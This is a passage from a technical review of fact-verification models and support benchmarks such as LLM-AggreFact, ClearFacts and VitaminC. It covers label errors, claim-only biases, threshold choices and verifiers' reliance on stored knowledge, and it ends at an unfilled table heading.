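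Better candidates did not reliably produce better verdicts. Deng and colleagues passed the top three abstracts to a separate copy of MultiVerS. On test labels they had reconstructed from SciFact-Open, its F1 rose from 65.6 with monoT5's ranking to 70.0 with +VeriRel's. On the official SciFact leaderboard, it rose only from 72.3 to 72.5, and the two rankings scored identically there when MultiVerS received the top ten abstracts. They left the other two collections out of this test because MultiVerS performed poorly on them even when given the correct documents.

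## Benchmarks of whether a document supports a claim

The search trials did not separate a verifier's errors from those of the search system that found its pages. Support benchmarks remove the search step. Each item pairs a claim with a fixed document and a human label for whether the document supports it. Many developers of small verifiers test them on LLM-AggreFact, a collection the MiniCheck team released in 2024, and use the average score to compare them with large language models.

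### What LLM-AggreFact contains

The original version, described in *MiniCheck*, combines ten data sets and has about 13,000 test claims in total. The claims in nine of the data sets are machine-generated, and the tenth, WiCE, uses sentences from Wikipedia.

| Data set | Source of the claims | Test claims | Average document length (words) | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 563 | 10 |
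| AggreFact-XSum | Shorter news summaries | 558 | 370 | 49 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 922 | 24 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 915 | 19 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 1,683 | 69 |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 103 | 77 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from four generative search engines | 1,088 | 1,841 | 27 |
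| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 100 | 76 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 506 | 20 |
| LFQA | Answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 1,911 | 380 | 41 |

Each summary comes with the text it summarises. The other claims come with pages that the writer cited or that someone retrieved before or after the claim was written. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled every data set. TofuEval's annotators were linguists.

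The annotators had used different scales, so the developers labeled a claim as supported only if the document fully supported it, and as unsupported otherwise. They left out two collections in which a language model had been told to make errors, because such errors don't resemble the ones models make unprompted. They also left out FActScore, the set of machine-written biographies, because its annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a verifier would receive. The maintainers later added RAGTruth, bringing the total to eleven data sets.

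A system's score is the average of its balanced accuracies on the data sets, unweighted by size, so a claim in WiCE counts about ten times as much as a claim in ExpertQA. AggreFact-CNN has about 56 unsupported claims, so each wrong verdict on one of them lowers the score for that set by almost a point. Sampling error alone gives each system's average across the original ten sets a margin of about one point either way.

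The fixed threshold of 0.5 (or the midpoint, for verifiers that score on a different range) represents the situation of a user who has a new kind of text and no labelled examples for tuning. A verifier can rank claims well and still do poorly at this threshold if its scores are generally too high or too low. When the developers tuned a threshold for each data set, one version of SummaC rose from 62.1 to 71.3 percent and AlignScore from 70.4 to 72.2, while MiniCheck rose only from 74.7 to 75.1. So about a third of MiniCheck's lead over AlignScore came from where its scores fell relative to the midpoint. The maintainers recommend that users try tuning the threshold, though they note that the strongest large models gain little from it.

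### The near-tie of 2024

In 2024, a verifier with 770 million parameters almost matched GPT-4 at less than one four-hundredth of the cost. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Data set | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
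| WiCE | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| REVEAL | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

The average gap of 0.6 points between MiniCheck and GPT-4 is within sampling error, but MiniCheck was seven points ahead on answers from search engines and eight points behind on Wikipedia sentences. The average is therefore little help in choosing between them for one kind of text.

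The cost ratio assumes one GPT-4 call per claim, but GPT-4 can judge all the sentences of a summary together if they share a source document. On the two TofuEval sets, this cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. That saving is mostly unavailable when each sentence has its own retrieved evidence. Splitting each claim into separate facts doubled GPT-4's cost for a gain of 0.3 points, and it lowered MiniCheck's average by 1.4 points.

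On ExpertQA, all three systems scored 58 or 59 percent, where guessing would give 50, and no system in the comparison scored above 60.0. The models differ widely in size and training, so problems with the labels may explain why their scores are so similar.

### Scores since 2024

In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) compare a wider range of models on all eleven data sets. They ran HalluGuard and the Qwen3 models themselves and took the other scores from the public leaderboard. Adding RAGTruth raised most averages slightly, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures. Claude 3 Opus's average, for example, rose from 74.1 to 74.8 although the model was the same.

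| Model | Parameters | Average (%) | ExpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 77.2 | 60.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 75.9 | 59.6 |
| HalluGuard-4B | 4 billion | 75.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.8 | 57.5 |
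| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 70.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 50.3 | 49.9 |

Size matters a good deal for models that are prompted without being trained for the task. The 1-billion-parameter Llama did no better than guessing, although MiniCheck had already shown that a smaller network could do well with the right training. Size makes little difference among the top models, where MiniCheck-7B, trained by Bespoke Labs, scores three points higher than a general model with almost 60 times as many parameters.

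HalluGuard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, so comparing the two rows shows what the fine-tuning added. Bergeron and colleagues had a large model write supported and unsupported claims about 86,000 web documents. They then trained the small model to prefer a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning about each claim over a much weaker model's. The average rose by 1.9 points, almost entirely from gains of 11 points on WiCE and 9 on ClaimVerify. These two sets have by far the longest documents, so the training may have helped mainly with finding evidence in long texts. Scores on most of the other sets barely changed, and the score on AggreFact-CNN fell by almost four points.

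The best scores have risen since, but not by much. Rao and colleagues' ThinknCheck reached 78.1 percent, and *GauntletScore* (2026) reports an average of 79.5 percent for a system built around two models, called readers. *GauntletScore* claims in its subtitle only to match the best published checkers, so the top scores on the benchmark were still around 80 percent. The readers averaged 77.9 and 77.3 percent when used alone. About half of the combined system's gain over the better reader came from AggreFact-CNN, which has only about 56 unsupported claims, so that part of the gain is uncertain. On ExpertQA, the combined system scored 60.0 percent, slightly below both readers.

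Bai and colleagues found similar results on six other benchmarks, all with two labels. The small verifier MiniCheck had an average macro F1 score of 81.4, and the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 83.7. Claude was 11 and 6 points ahead on two of the benchmarks, but MiniCheck was slightly better on average across the other four.

Small verifiers did about as well on this kind of test as large models from 2024 and 2025. Those large models have much stronger successors, so the scores are not evidence that small verifiers match the best models of 2026.

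### Wrong and disputable labels

When the leading systems are within two or three points of each other, errors in the human labels can decide their order. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact sets, SciFact, Hover (claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about complicated material such as financial tables).

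A language model first removed statements that can't be checked without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is undefined. That step discarded about 42 percent of the candidates. A second filter dropped claims copied almost word for word from the document. The final sample had 1,749 claims, split almost evenly between the two labels.

Four large models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every claim and gave reasons. For about 40 percent of the claims, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. A fifth model checked the reasoning behind those differing verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. This left 344 claims where the reasoning against the human label looked sound. Five of the researchers checked these by hand, with two people reviewing each claim and spending about four minutes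 on it.

They found that 117 claims (6.7 percent of the sample) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. In the remaining 68 cases, the original label was right and the large model was wrong. About half of these errors came from missing a small detail of the claim, and another third from misreading the evidence.

In one ambiguous case, a news claim used "Red Devils" where the document had "United", so whether a reader accepts the claim may depend on knowing that both mean Manchester United. Other ambiguous claims rounded a figure in the document or supplied a person's full name where the document gave only part of it. The checkers initially agreed on only 52 percent of the 344 claims, before a second round in which they looked for mistakes in their own annotations.

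Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and set the ambiguous claims aside. They call the resulting 1,590 claims ClearFacts and the 159 ambiguous ones GrayFacts. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, for nine verifiers that received no solved examples. The GrayFacts scores use the original labels.

| Verifier | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
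| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth. The exact ranks don't mean much, because the third to sixth verifiers are within two points of each other and the sample is too small to separate them reliably. The change relative to o1 is clearer, since MiniCheck was level with it on the original labels and four points behind on the corrected ones.

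Part of this change comes from how Seo and colleagues chose claims for review. They reviewed a label only if at least one of four large models disagreed with it. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed it, and MiniCheck's correct answer still counts as a mistake. They left the four models out of the ranking to limit the bias, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and probably disagrees with annotators in many of the same places. MiniCheck might have ranked higher if the review had also covered its disagreements with the labels.

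The same selection probably explains the strange scores on GrayFacts. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had produced a persuasive argument against its label, so other large models were bound to contradict most of those labels too. Guessing would usually score near 50, so o1's 9.4 means that its answers contradicted almost every label. MiniCheck's higher score shows mainly that it differs from the large models. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks differ in how they treat unclear cases, which may also be true.

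Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16 percent figure to the full data sets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample and did not inspect the claims on which all four models agreed with the label.

Bad labels are probably a large part of why no system gets past 59 percent on ExpertQA. The reviewed sample had 100 ExpertQA claims, 50 labeled supported and 50 labeled unsupported. After the review, 57 were supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous. At least 21 of the 50 "unsupported" labels were therefore wrong or disputable, even though the filter had already removed the vaguest claims. On the corrected claims, MiniCheck-7B had a macro F1 of 78.8 and o1 had 83.8, but these scores can't be compared directly with the 59 percent because LLM-AggreFact uses a different measure and a different mix of claims.

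Other benchmarks have similar problems, though not always in the same direction. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two sets of news summaries from the TRUE collection. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the label didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. The original annotators had often missed errors, and when both models found an unsupported statement that the annotators had passed, the reviewers nearly always confirmed it.

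The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which could easily have swayed them. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a vote in which each model counted as much as a person. The rates of 71 and 87 percent are therefore probably biased in the models' favor. Even so, both studies suggest that a one-point lead on a benchmark is weak evidence of a real difference between verifiers.

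### Claims that need several steps

Seo and colleagues also tested the large models with nine solved examples in addition to the instruction, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Almost every model improved. OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B. Four other sets of nine examples gave nearly the same scores for the four models tested with them, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

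The examples seem to work partly by making the models stricter. o1 accepted about 86 percent of the ambiguous claims without examples and 60 percent with them, close to MiniCheck's 56 percent. An instruction alone doesn't specify how much inference the annotators allowed. A trained verifier has learned this from thousands of examples, so comparing it with a large model that was given none favors the verifier.

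The gap between o1 and MiniCheck comes mostly from the two sets that require the most reasoning. Seo and colleagues responded by building ClearCheck, a small verifier included in the table.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact claims | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with nine examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
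| 8B model trained on ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck-8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

MiniCheck trails o1 by 16 points on CoverBench and 10 on Hover, but by only about 3 on the other two groups. Some of these figures may be wrong, because o1's four scores are too low to produce its overall score of 88.7. The paper's appendix gives higher scores that are consistent with that total (90.9 on the LLM-AggreFact claims, 78.5 on CoverBench and 87.9 on Hover). With these scores, CoverBench and Hover account for about three-fifths of the overall gap, though they contain only a third of the claims. The rest comes mostly from ordinary LLM-AggreFact claims, where MiniCheck trails by four points.

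CoverBench also tests how well a verifier handles tables and structured data, which are rare in verifiers' training text. MiniCheck's score of 59.3 may therefore reflect unfamiliar formats as much as weak reasoning. Hover is a cleaner test of multi-step reasoning because its evidence is ordinary Wikipedia prose spread over several articles.

Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck partly on claims built from chains of facts in Wikipedia. A language model extracts a fact from one article, such as "Computers can execute programs." It then generates a question about that fact, such as "What is a computer program?", and retrieves another article to answer it. After several rounds, it writes a claim that depends on the whole chain. They make a claim unsupported by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim. They added 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI and trained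 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

The new examples raised the score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0 and on Hover from 75.6 to 81.0, with no loss on the other sets. ClearCheck closed more than half of the gap with o1 on Hover but less than half on CoverBench. One would expect this difference, because the model was trained on chains of Wikipedia articles, which resemble Hover's claims much more than CoverBench's tables. So part of the model's weakness came from its training data rather than its size, though the experiment doesn't show how much a model this small could improve with better data.

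ClearCheck learned to give both a bare verdict and a verdict preceded by written reasoning for each training example. When it was trained on bare verdicts alone, its overall score fell to 80.9, no better than the ANLI model that had learned both ways. The multi-step examples therefore seem to have helped only in combination with written reasoning. Yet once trained both ways, ClearCheck scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. This complicates Rao and colleagues' result, in which a small model that gave only a verdict did very badly. The benefit may come from learning from reasoning, even if the model skips the reasoning in use, and skipping it takes much less compute per check.

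### What a score means in use

The share of unsupported claims ranges from 10 to 77 percent across the LLM-AggreFact datasets. It could be much lower in a good generator's output, in which case most of the claims a verifier flags can be supported ones, even if its balanced accuracy is high.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a verifier correctly classifies 80 percent of the supported claims and 80 percent of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80 percent, which is about the best average on the benchmark.

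| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The verifier catches 40 errors, but it raises 230 alarms to do so, and only 17 percent of them are real. In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, and a the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake:

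Share of alarms that are real = u × r / [ u × r + (1 − u) × a ]

The check still reduces the share of unsupported claims, from 5 percent at the start to 1.3 percent among the 770 claims that pass. A person or a larger model reviewing only the flagged claims would have to look at less than a quarter of all claims. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged sentence would remove almost five supported sentences for each unsupported one.

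A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would suit this case better. A second verifier might flag 60 percent of unsupported claims and only 2 percent of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 79 percent, so it would rank below the first on a leaderboard. On the same 1,000 claims, it would raise 49 alarms, 30 of them correct. Which verifier is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which balanced accuracy doesn't take into account. The midpoint threshold is therefore reasonable for comparing systems but a poor default for using one.

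Checking a claim against several documents changes the error rates again. Under *MiniCheck*'s any-document rule, with n documents, independent errors and a false acceptance rate of f for each document:

Chance of accepting the unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5 percent and ten documents, this gives the overall rate of 40 percent worked out earlier. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent, the verifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.5 percent per document.

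The verifier in the table wrongly accepts 20 percent of unsupported claims when it checks one document, so with ten it would accept 89 percent and catch about 5 of the 50. It would also raise fewer false alarms, since a supported claim has more chances to pass. If exactly one of the ten documents supports each good claim, false alarms fall from 190 to about 25. The effect is like unintentionally making the threshold much more lenient. Even with correlated errors, a threshold chosen for one document is likely to be too lenient for ten.

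This also happens within a single long document. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck reads about 500 words at a time and keeps the highest score, so an unsupported claim has about four chances to pass in an average WiCE or ClaimVerify document.

### Rerankers and verifiers on the same labels

No published study appears to have compared relevance rerankers with trained verifiers on the same support benchmark. The closest studies compare related models on related tasks.

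*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) tests how well rerankers and entailment models rank sentences by their usefulness as evidence for checking a claim. It scores the rankings by NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is 1 when the most useful sentences come first. A reranker trained further for the task scored 0.89, close to GPT-4o's 0.91. An entailment model, also trained further, scored 0.57, lower than a simple similarity score at 0.77.

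The reranker was clearly better at finding evidence, but this comparison doesn't test whether either model can tell support from refutation. The entailment model's poor result may also be partly due to the ranking method. This method first used the entailment scores to decide whether the evidence as a whole supported or refuted the claim, then sorted sentences by their probability of that label. A wrong decision would push the best evidence towards the bottom.

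A second comparison comes from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), which tests a system for repairing citations in scientific text. Its ranker is BM25, a word-matching formula, not a trained reranker. BM25 found the passage that a sentence should have cited 69 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the verifier's score.

On SciFact, the study then looked at pairs in which the evidence either supports or refutes the claim. Word overlap (shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in both texts) averaged 0.064 for supported claims and 0.055 for refuted ones, so it barely helps to tell them apart. The verifier's average probability of support was 0.83 for supported claims and 0.50 for refuted ones. The study calls this a clean separation, but averages alone can't establish that. With an average of 0.50, many refuted claims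 may well have scored above the usual threshold and passed. The results favour the system's design, in which BM25 proposes a passage and the verifier decides whether to accept it.

Anyone with a reranker could easily run a direct test by scoring the LLM-AggreFact pairs and fitting a threshold on the validation claims. The reranker would probably do best on FactCheck-GPT, where annotators judged some of the documents irrelevant to the claim. It would probably do little better than guessing on the summaries, because even an unsupported summary is on the same topic as its article.

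## Claims whose evidence is missing, false or in conflict

A verifier that matched every label in a support benchmark could still accept false claims and reject true ones. The table gives an example of each combination and the verdict an ideal verifier would reach.

| Claim | Document | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Simona Halep has won Wimbledon." | A report of her win in July 2019 | Supported | True |
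| "Simona Halep has never won Wimbledon." | A 2018 profile saying that she has never won it | Supported | False |
| "Mr Juncker was President of the European Commission." | An article that names him without his title | Unsupported | True |
| "Mr Juncker was President of the European Central Bank." | The same article | Unsupported | False |

Support and truth agree on the report of Halep's win because the report is accurate, which the verifier has no way to check.

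If a verifier correctly judges that the 2018 profile supports the claim, it passes a false claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, where the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" stopped being true in July 2019. Storing each document's date helps with outdated sources, because the claim that she hadn't won by 2018 is still true. It doesn't help with a source that was wrong from the start, such as the passage that calls Toronto the capital of Canada.

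Claims that are true but absent from the document can be common. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 news summaries written by BART. The article supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were true but not in the article, 421 were neither in the article nor confirmed elsewhere, and 55 misrepresented something in the article. An ideal verifier would flag the 917 that the article didn't support, and 48 percent of those would be true. The real share may be higher, because the annotators labelled an item non-factual if they found nothing about it online.

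That percentage shouldn't be applied to other generators. BART was trained on human-written summaries that often contain details missing from the source articles, so it became more likely to add background.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector whose results show how much judging support differs from judging truth. It uses a name's probability given the rest of the summary, its probability given both the rest of the summary and the article, and whether the name appears in the article. The detector was 93.1 percent accurate on support, but simply checking whether the name appears in the article was 92.9 percent accurate. The gap was larger on truth, where the detector reached 91.0 percent and the simple check 81.3 percent. That extra accuracy probably comes from facts the language models stored during training.

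Researchers disagree about whether it is an error for a summary to add a true fact that isn't in its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) argues that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. But someone who has only the article can't tell Juncker's real title from an invented one. A system can search for another document that gives the title, but it is then checking again whether a document supports the claim.

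The false claim about the Central Bank and the true claim about the Commission both get the verdict "unsupported", so that verdict is a better reason to look for more evidence than to call a claim false.

### Verdicts from the claim alone

A verifier can get many verdicts right without using the document. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. The model was 61.7 percent accurate on three labels, where always choosing the same label would score 33.3 percent. The leading system that used evidence scored only about 8 points higher than the claim-only model.

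Much of this came from how the annotators wrote the claims. They often made a true claim false by adding a negation, so 83 percent of the training claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", as were 90 percent of those containing "yet to". The problem is worse when claims labeled "not enough information" are removed. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa model classified 79.1 percent of the remaining claims correctly from the claim alone and 92.2 percent with the evidence.

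BERT may also have learned some of the facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its original training data. To estimate how much stored knowledge contributes, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3 percent with pretrained word vectors and 54.1 percent with random ones, so the claims' wording seems to explain most of the result. But word vectors contain much less knowledge than BERT, so the comparison may understate how much knowledge contributes to BERT's score.

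They then built a test in which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that reverse the facts:

| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refuted | Supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supported | Refuted |

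Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence gets exactly half the pairs right. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Three models that receive the evidence scored 81 to 86 percent on ordinary FEVER claims with these two labels, but 56 to 59 percent on the newly written pairs.

These low scores don't mean the models completely ignored the evidence. All the originals were pairs that one of the three models had classified correctly, probably with help from cues in the claims. Reversing the facts would often make those cues point to the wrong label, so a model that used only the claim could score below 50 percent on the new pairs.

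Changing the training procedure removed only part of the bias. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to training claims that had a giveaway phrase but not its usual label. This raised BERT's score on the new pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent and lowered its FEVER accuracy from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. The best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.3 percent on the symmetric test, about 10 points more than ordinary training.

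### Pairing a claim with opposite evidence

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) introduced VitaminC, a training dataset that pairs each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, usually one that supports the claim and one that refutes it.

Most of the evidence in VitaminC comes from edits to Wikipedia. Annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 107,000 of the edits changed a fact. They then wrote claims whose label depends on which version of the sentence serves as evidence. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence refutes a claim that sales exceeded 5 million and the new one supports it. The annotators avoided copying exact figures where they could, because shared words might have revealed the label. VitaminC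 has about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs, including 163,000 based on hand-edited FEVER evidence.

The principle is the same as in MiniCheck's paired examples, but most VitaminC edits produce an outright contradiction, which MiniCheck's deletions rarely do.

The table compares three versions of ALBERT, a small language model. MNLI is a large, general entailment dataset that lacks VitaminC's paired evidence. The last column shows how often the model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when given the opposite evidence.

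| Training data | FEVER accuracy (%) | Accuracy on real Wikipedia edits (%) | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.6 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

Training on VitaminC made the model much more sensitive to evidence and lowered its FEVER score by less than one point. Adding MNLI helped far less, so more entailment data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The accuracy on Wikipedia edits is somewhat inflated because the same procedure produced the training and test examples. Accuracy rose less, from 62.0 to 68.8 percent, on claims that other teams had designed to fool FEVER-trained models.

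VitaminC teaches a model to judge a claim against the evidence it is given, but not to tell which version of the evidence is true. One edit to the biography of the boxer Diego Corrales changed the description of his father from Puerto Rican to African American, and the correct label for a claim about his father depends on which version the model receives. The better a verifier learns to follow the given evidence, the more reliably it will accept a false claim that a false document supports.

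### Stored knowledge in newer verifiers

Many newer verifiers start from large language models, which store far more facts than BERT. A stored fact can lead the verifier to a correct verdict when the document lacks the evidence, or to an incorrect one when the document contradicts that fact.

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 to check claims without documents. It gave a verdict on about half of them and labelled the rest "not enough evidence". They also had the model write supporting, refuting or neutral texts to guide a search for evidence. About half of the evidence found was unique to each approach, yet the final verdicts stayed much the same. This may be because the model relied on stored knowledge, or because the searches shared the other half of the evidence.

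Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested dependence on evidence more directly. A verifier labels a claim and cites the sentences it used. The test deletes those sentences, asks for a new verdict, and repeats this for four rounds. All the claims are ones that the original document supports or refutes. A verifier that depends on the evidence should therefore switch to "not enough information" after the deletion, which the test counts as lost accuracy:

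Accuracy lost after round r = 1 − (accuracy after round r) / (accuracy with all the evidence)

These are the results on FEVER. The last two rows are fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence (%) | Lost after one deletion (%) | Lost after four deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
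| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama, trained with deletions (REAL) | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy and almost no dependence on the cited evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this mainly to stored knowledge, but their training data had no claims labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model had apparently never seen an example where it should withhold a verdict. Its verdicts were still right about 86 percent of the time, averaged over the four rounds. The wording of FEVER's claims, which can give away the label, could explain much of that accuracy, since a model given only the claim had already scored 79 percent on the same two labels. Some of the remaining sentences may also have repeated the evidence.

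The study also compared the models' internal states. As sentences were removed from the document, the untrained Llama's states generally moved towards those it had when it received no document. This fits the stored-knowledge explanation, but an input with most of its evidence removed would resemble an input with no evidence, regardless of what the model based its verdict on.

The REAL version was trained on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without it, when the correct answer was "not enough information". The test uses nearly the same deletion, so a high score on FEVER is expected. More impressively, the model lost 92 to 96 percent of its accuracy after one deletion on three other collections, without further training. With full evidence, however, it was sometimes less accurate than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 74.9 percent on climate claims compared with 84.5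 percent.

To see what happens when a document contradicts a fact the model has memorized, researchers have to change the evidence rather than delete it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested generators this way by changing a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and having six language models answer the question again. The models repeated the original value, which must have come from memory, for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

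A small entailment model essentially guessed when used to separate claims based on the edited passages from claims made from memory. Its average ROC AUC was 0.514, and three other entailment models did no better. For one generator, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5 percent of the other cited claims did. A good support checker should have separated these easily, but the claims from memory had the higher average entailment score, 0.33 compared with 0.21.

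Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks can't detect claims a generator makes from memory, because the generator picks citations that agree with its answer. That can't be the reason here, because they edited the passages to remove the remembered value. A simpler explanation is that the entailment model handled these passages badly, since it gave low scores even to claims that the passages stated. It may also have scored the remembered values higher because they were true and the edited ones were false. The 35 cases from memory are too few to settle this, and verifiers trained on longer documents might do better.

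### Scoring truth without a document

Some models are designed to use stored knowledge to score whether a statement is true, without receiving any evidence. The best-known small one is Vera (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to the health-search system of the same name. It has about 5 billion parameters and scores commonsense statements from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 1 (certainly correct).

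Its training data has about 7 million statements. Around 6 million come from two databases of everyday facts, including false versions made by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random one. Another 400,000 come from 19 question-answering collections, with each possible answer rewritten as a statement. For some questions, a language model supplied more wrong answers.

The training loss combines the pointwise and listwise losses used for rerankers, with labels for correctness instead of relevance. Each list contains one correct statement and the false ones made from the same question or fact. A third term pulls together the model's internal representations of statements with the same label and pushes apart those of statements with different labels. After training, the developers divided the raw scores by a constant to correct the model's overconfidence.

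On problems resembling its training data, the model was 85.5 percent accurate, compared with 79.5 percent for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. On two groups of less familiar problems, it scored 81.7 and 83.4 percent, about 4 points above Flan-T5 on each. It also beat GPT-4, though Liu and colleagues warn that their method may have underestimated GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

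Liu and colleagues also collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported in ChatGPT's answers and wrote a corrected version of each. The model caught 74 percent of the errors, and 91 percent of the statements it flagged were errors, which works out to 20 correct flags and 2 false alarms. It scored the statement that a marble would sink in mercury at 0.04 and the correction that it would float at 0.96, but it scored the false claim that a triangle can have a diagonal at 0.80.

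The model isn't designed to check encyclopedic facts. *Vera* gives "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" as an example of a statement outside the model's scope, so the claim about Toronto is outside it too. The model still scores such claims, with no warning that they are out of scope. It is also unreliable on rephrased or negated statements.

General language models can try to judge encyclopedic claims from memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests this on nine collections with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. It measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

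| Method | Facts about cities | Little-known facts (PopQA) | Multilingual claims (X-Fact) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
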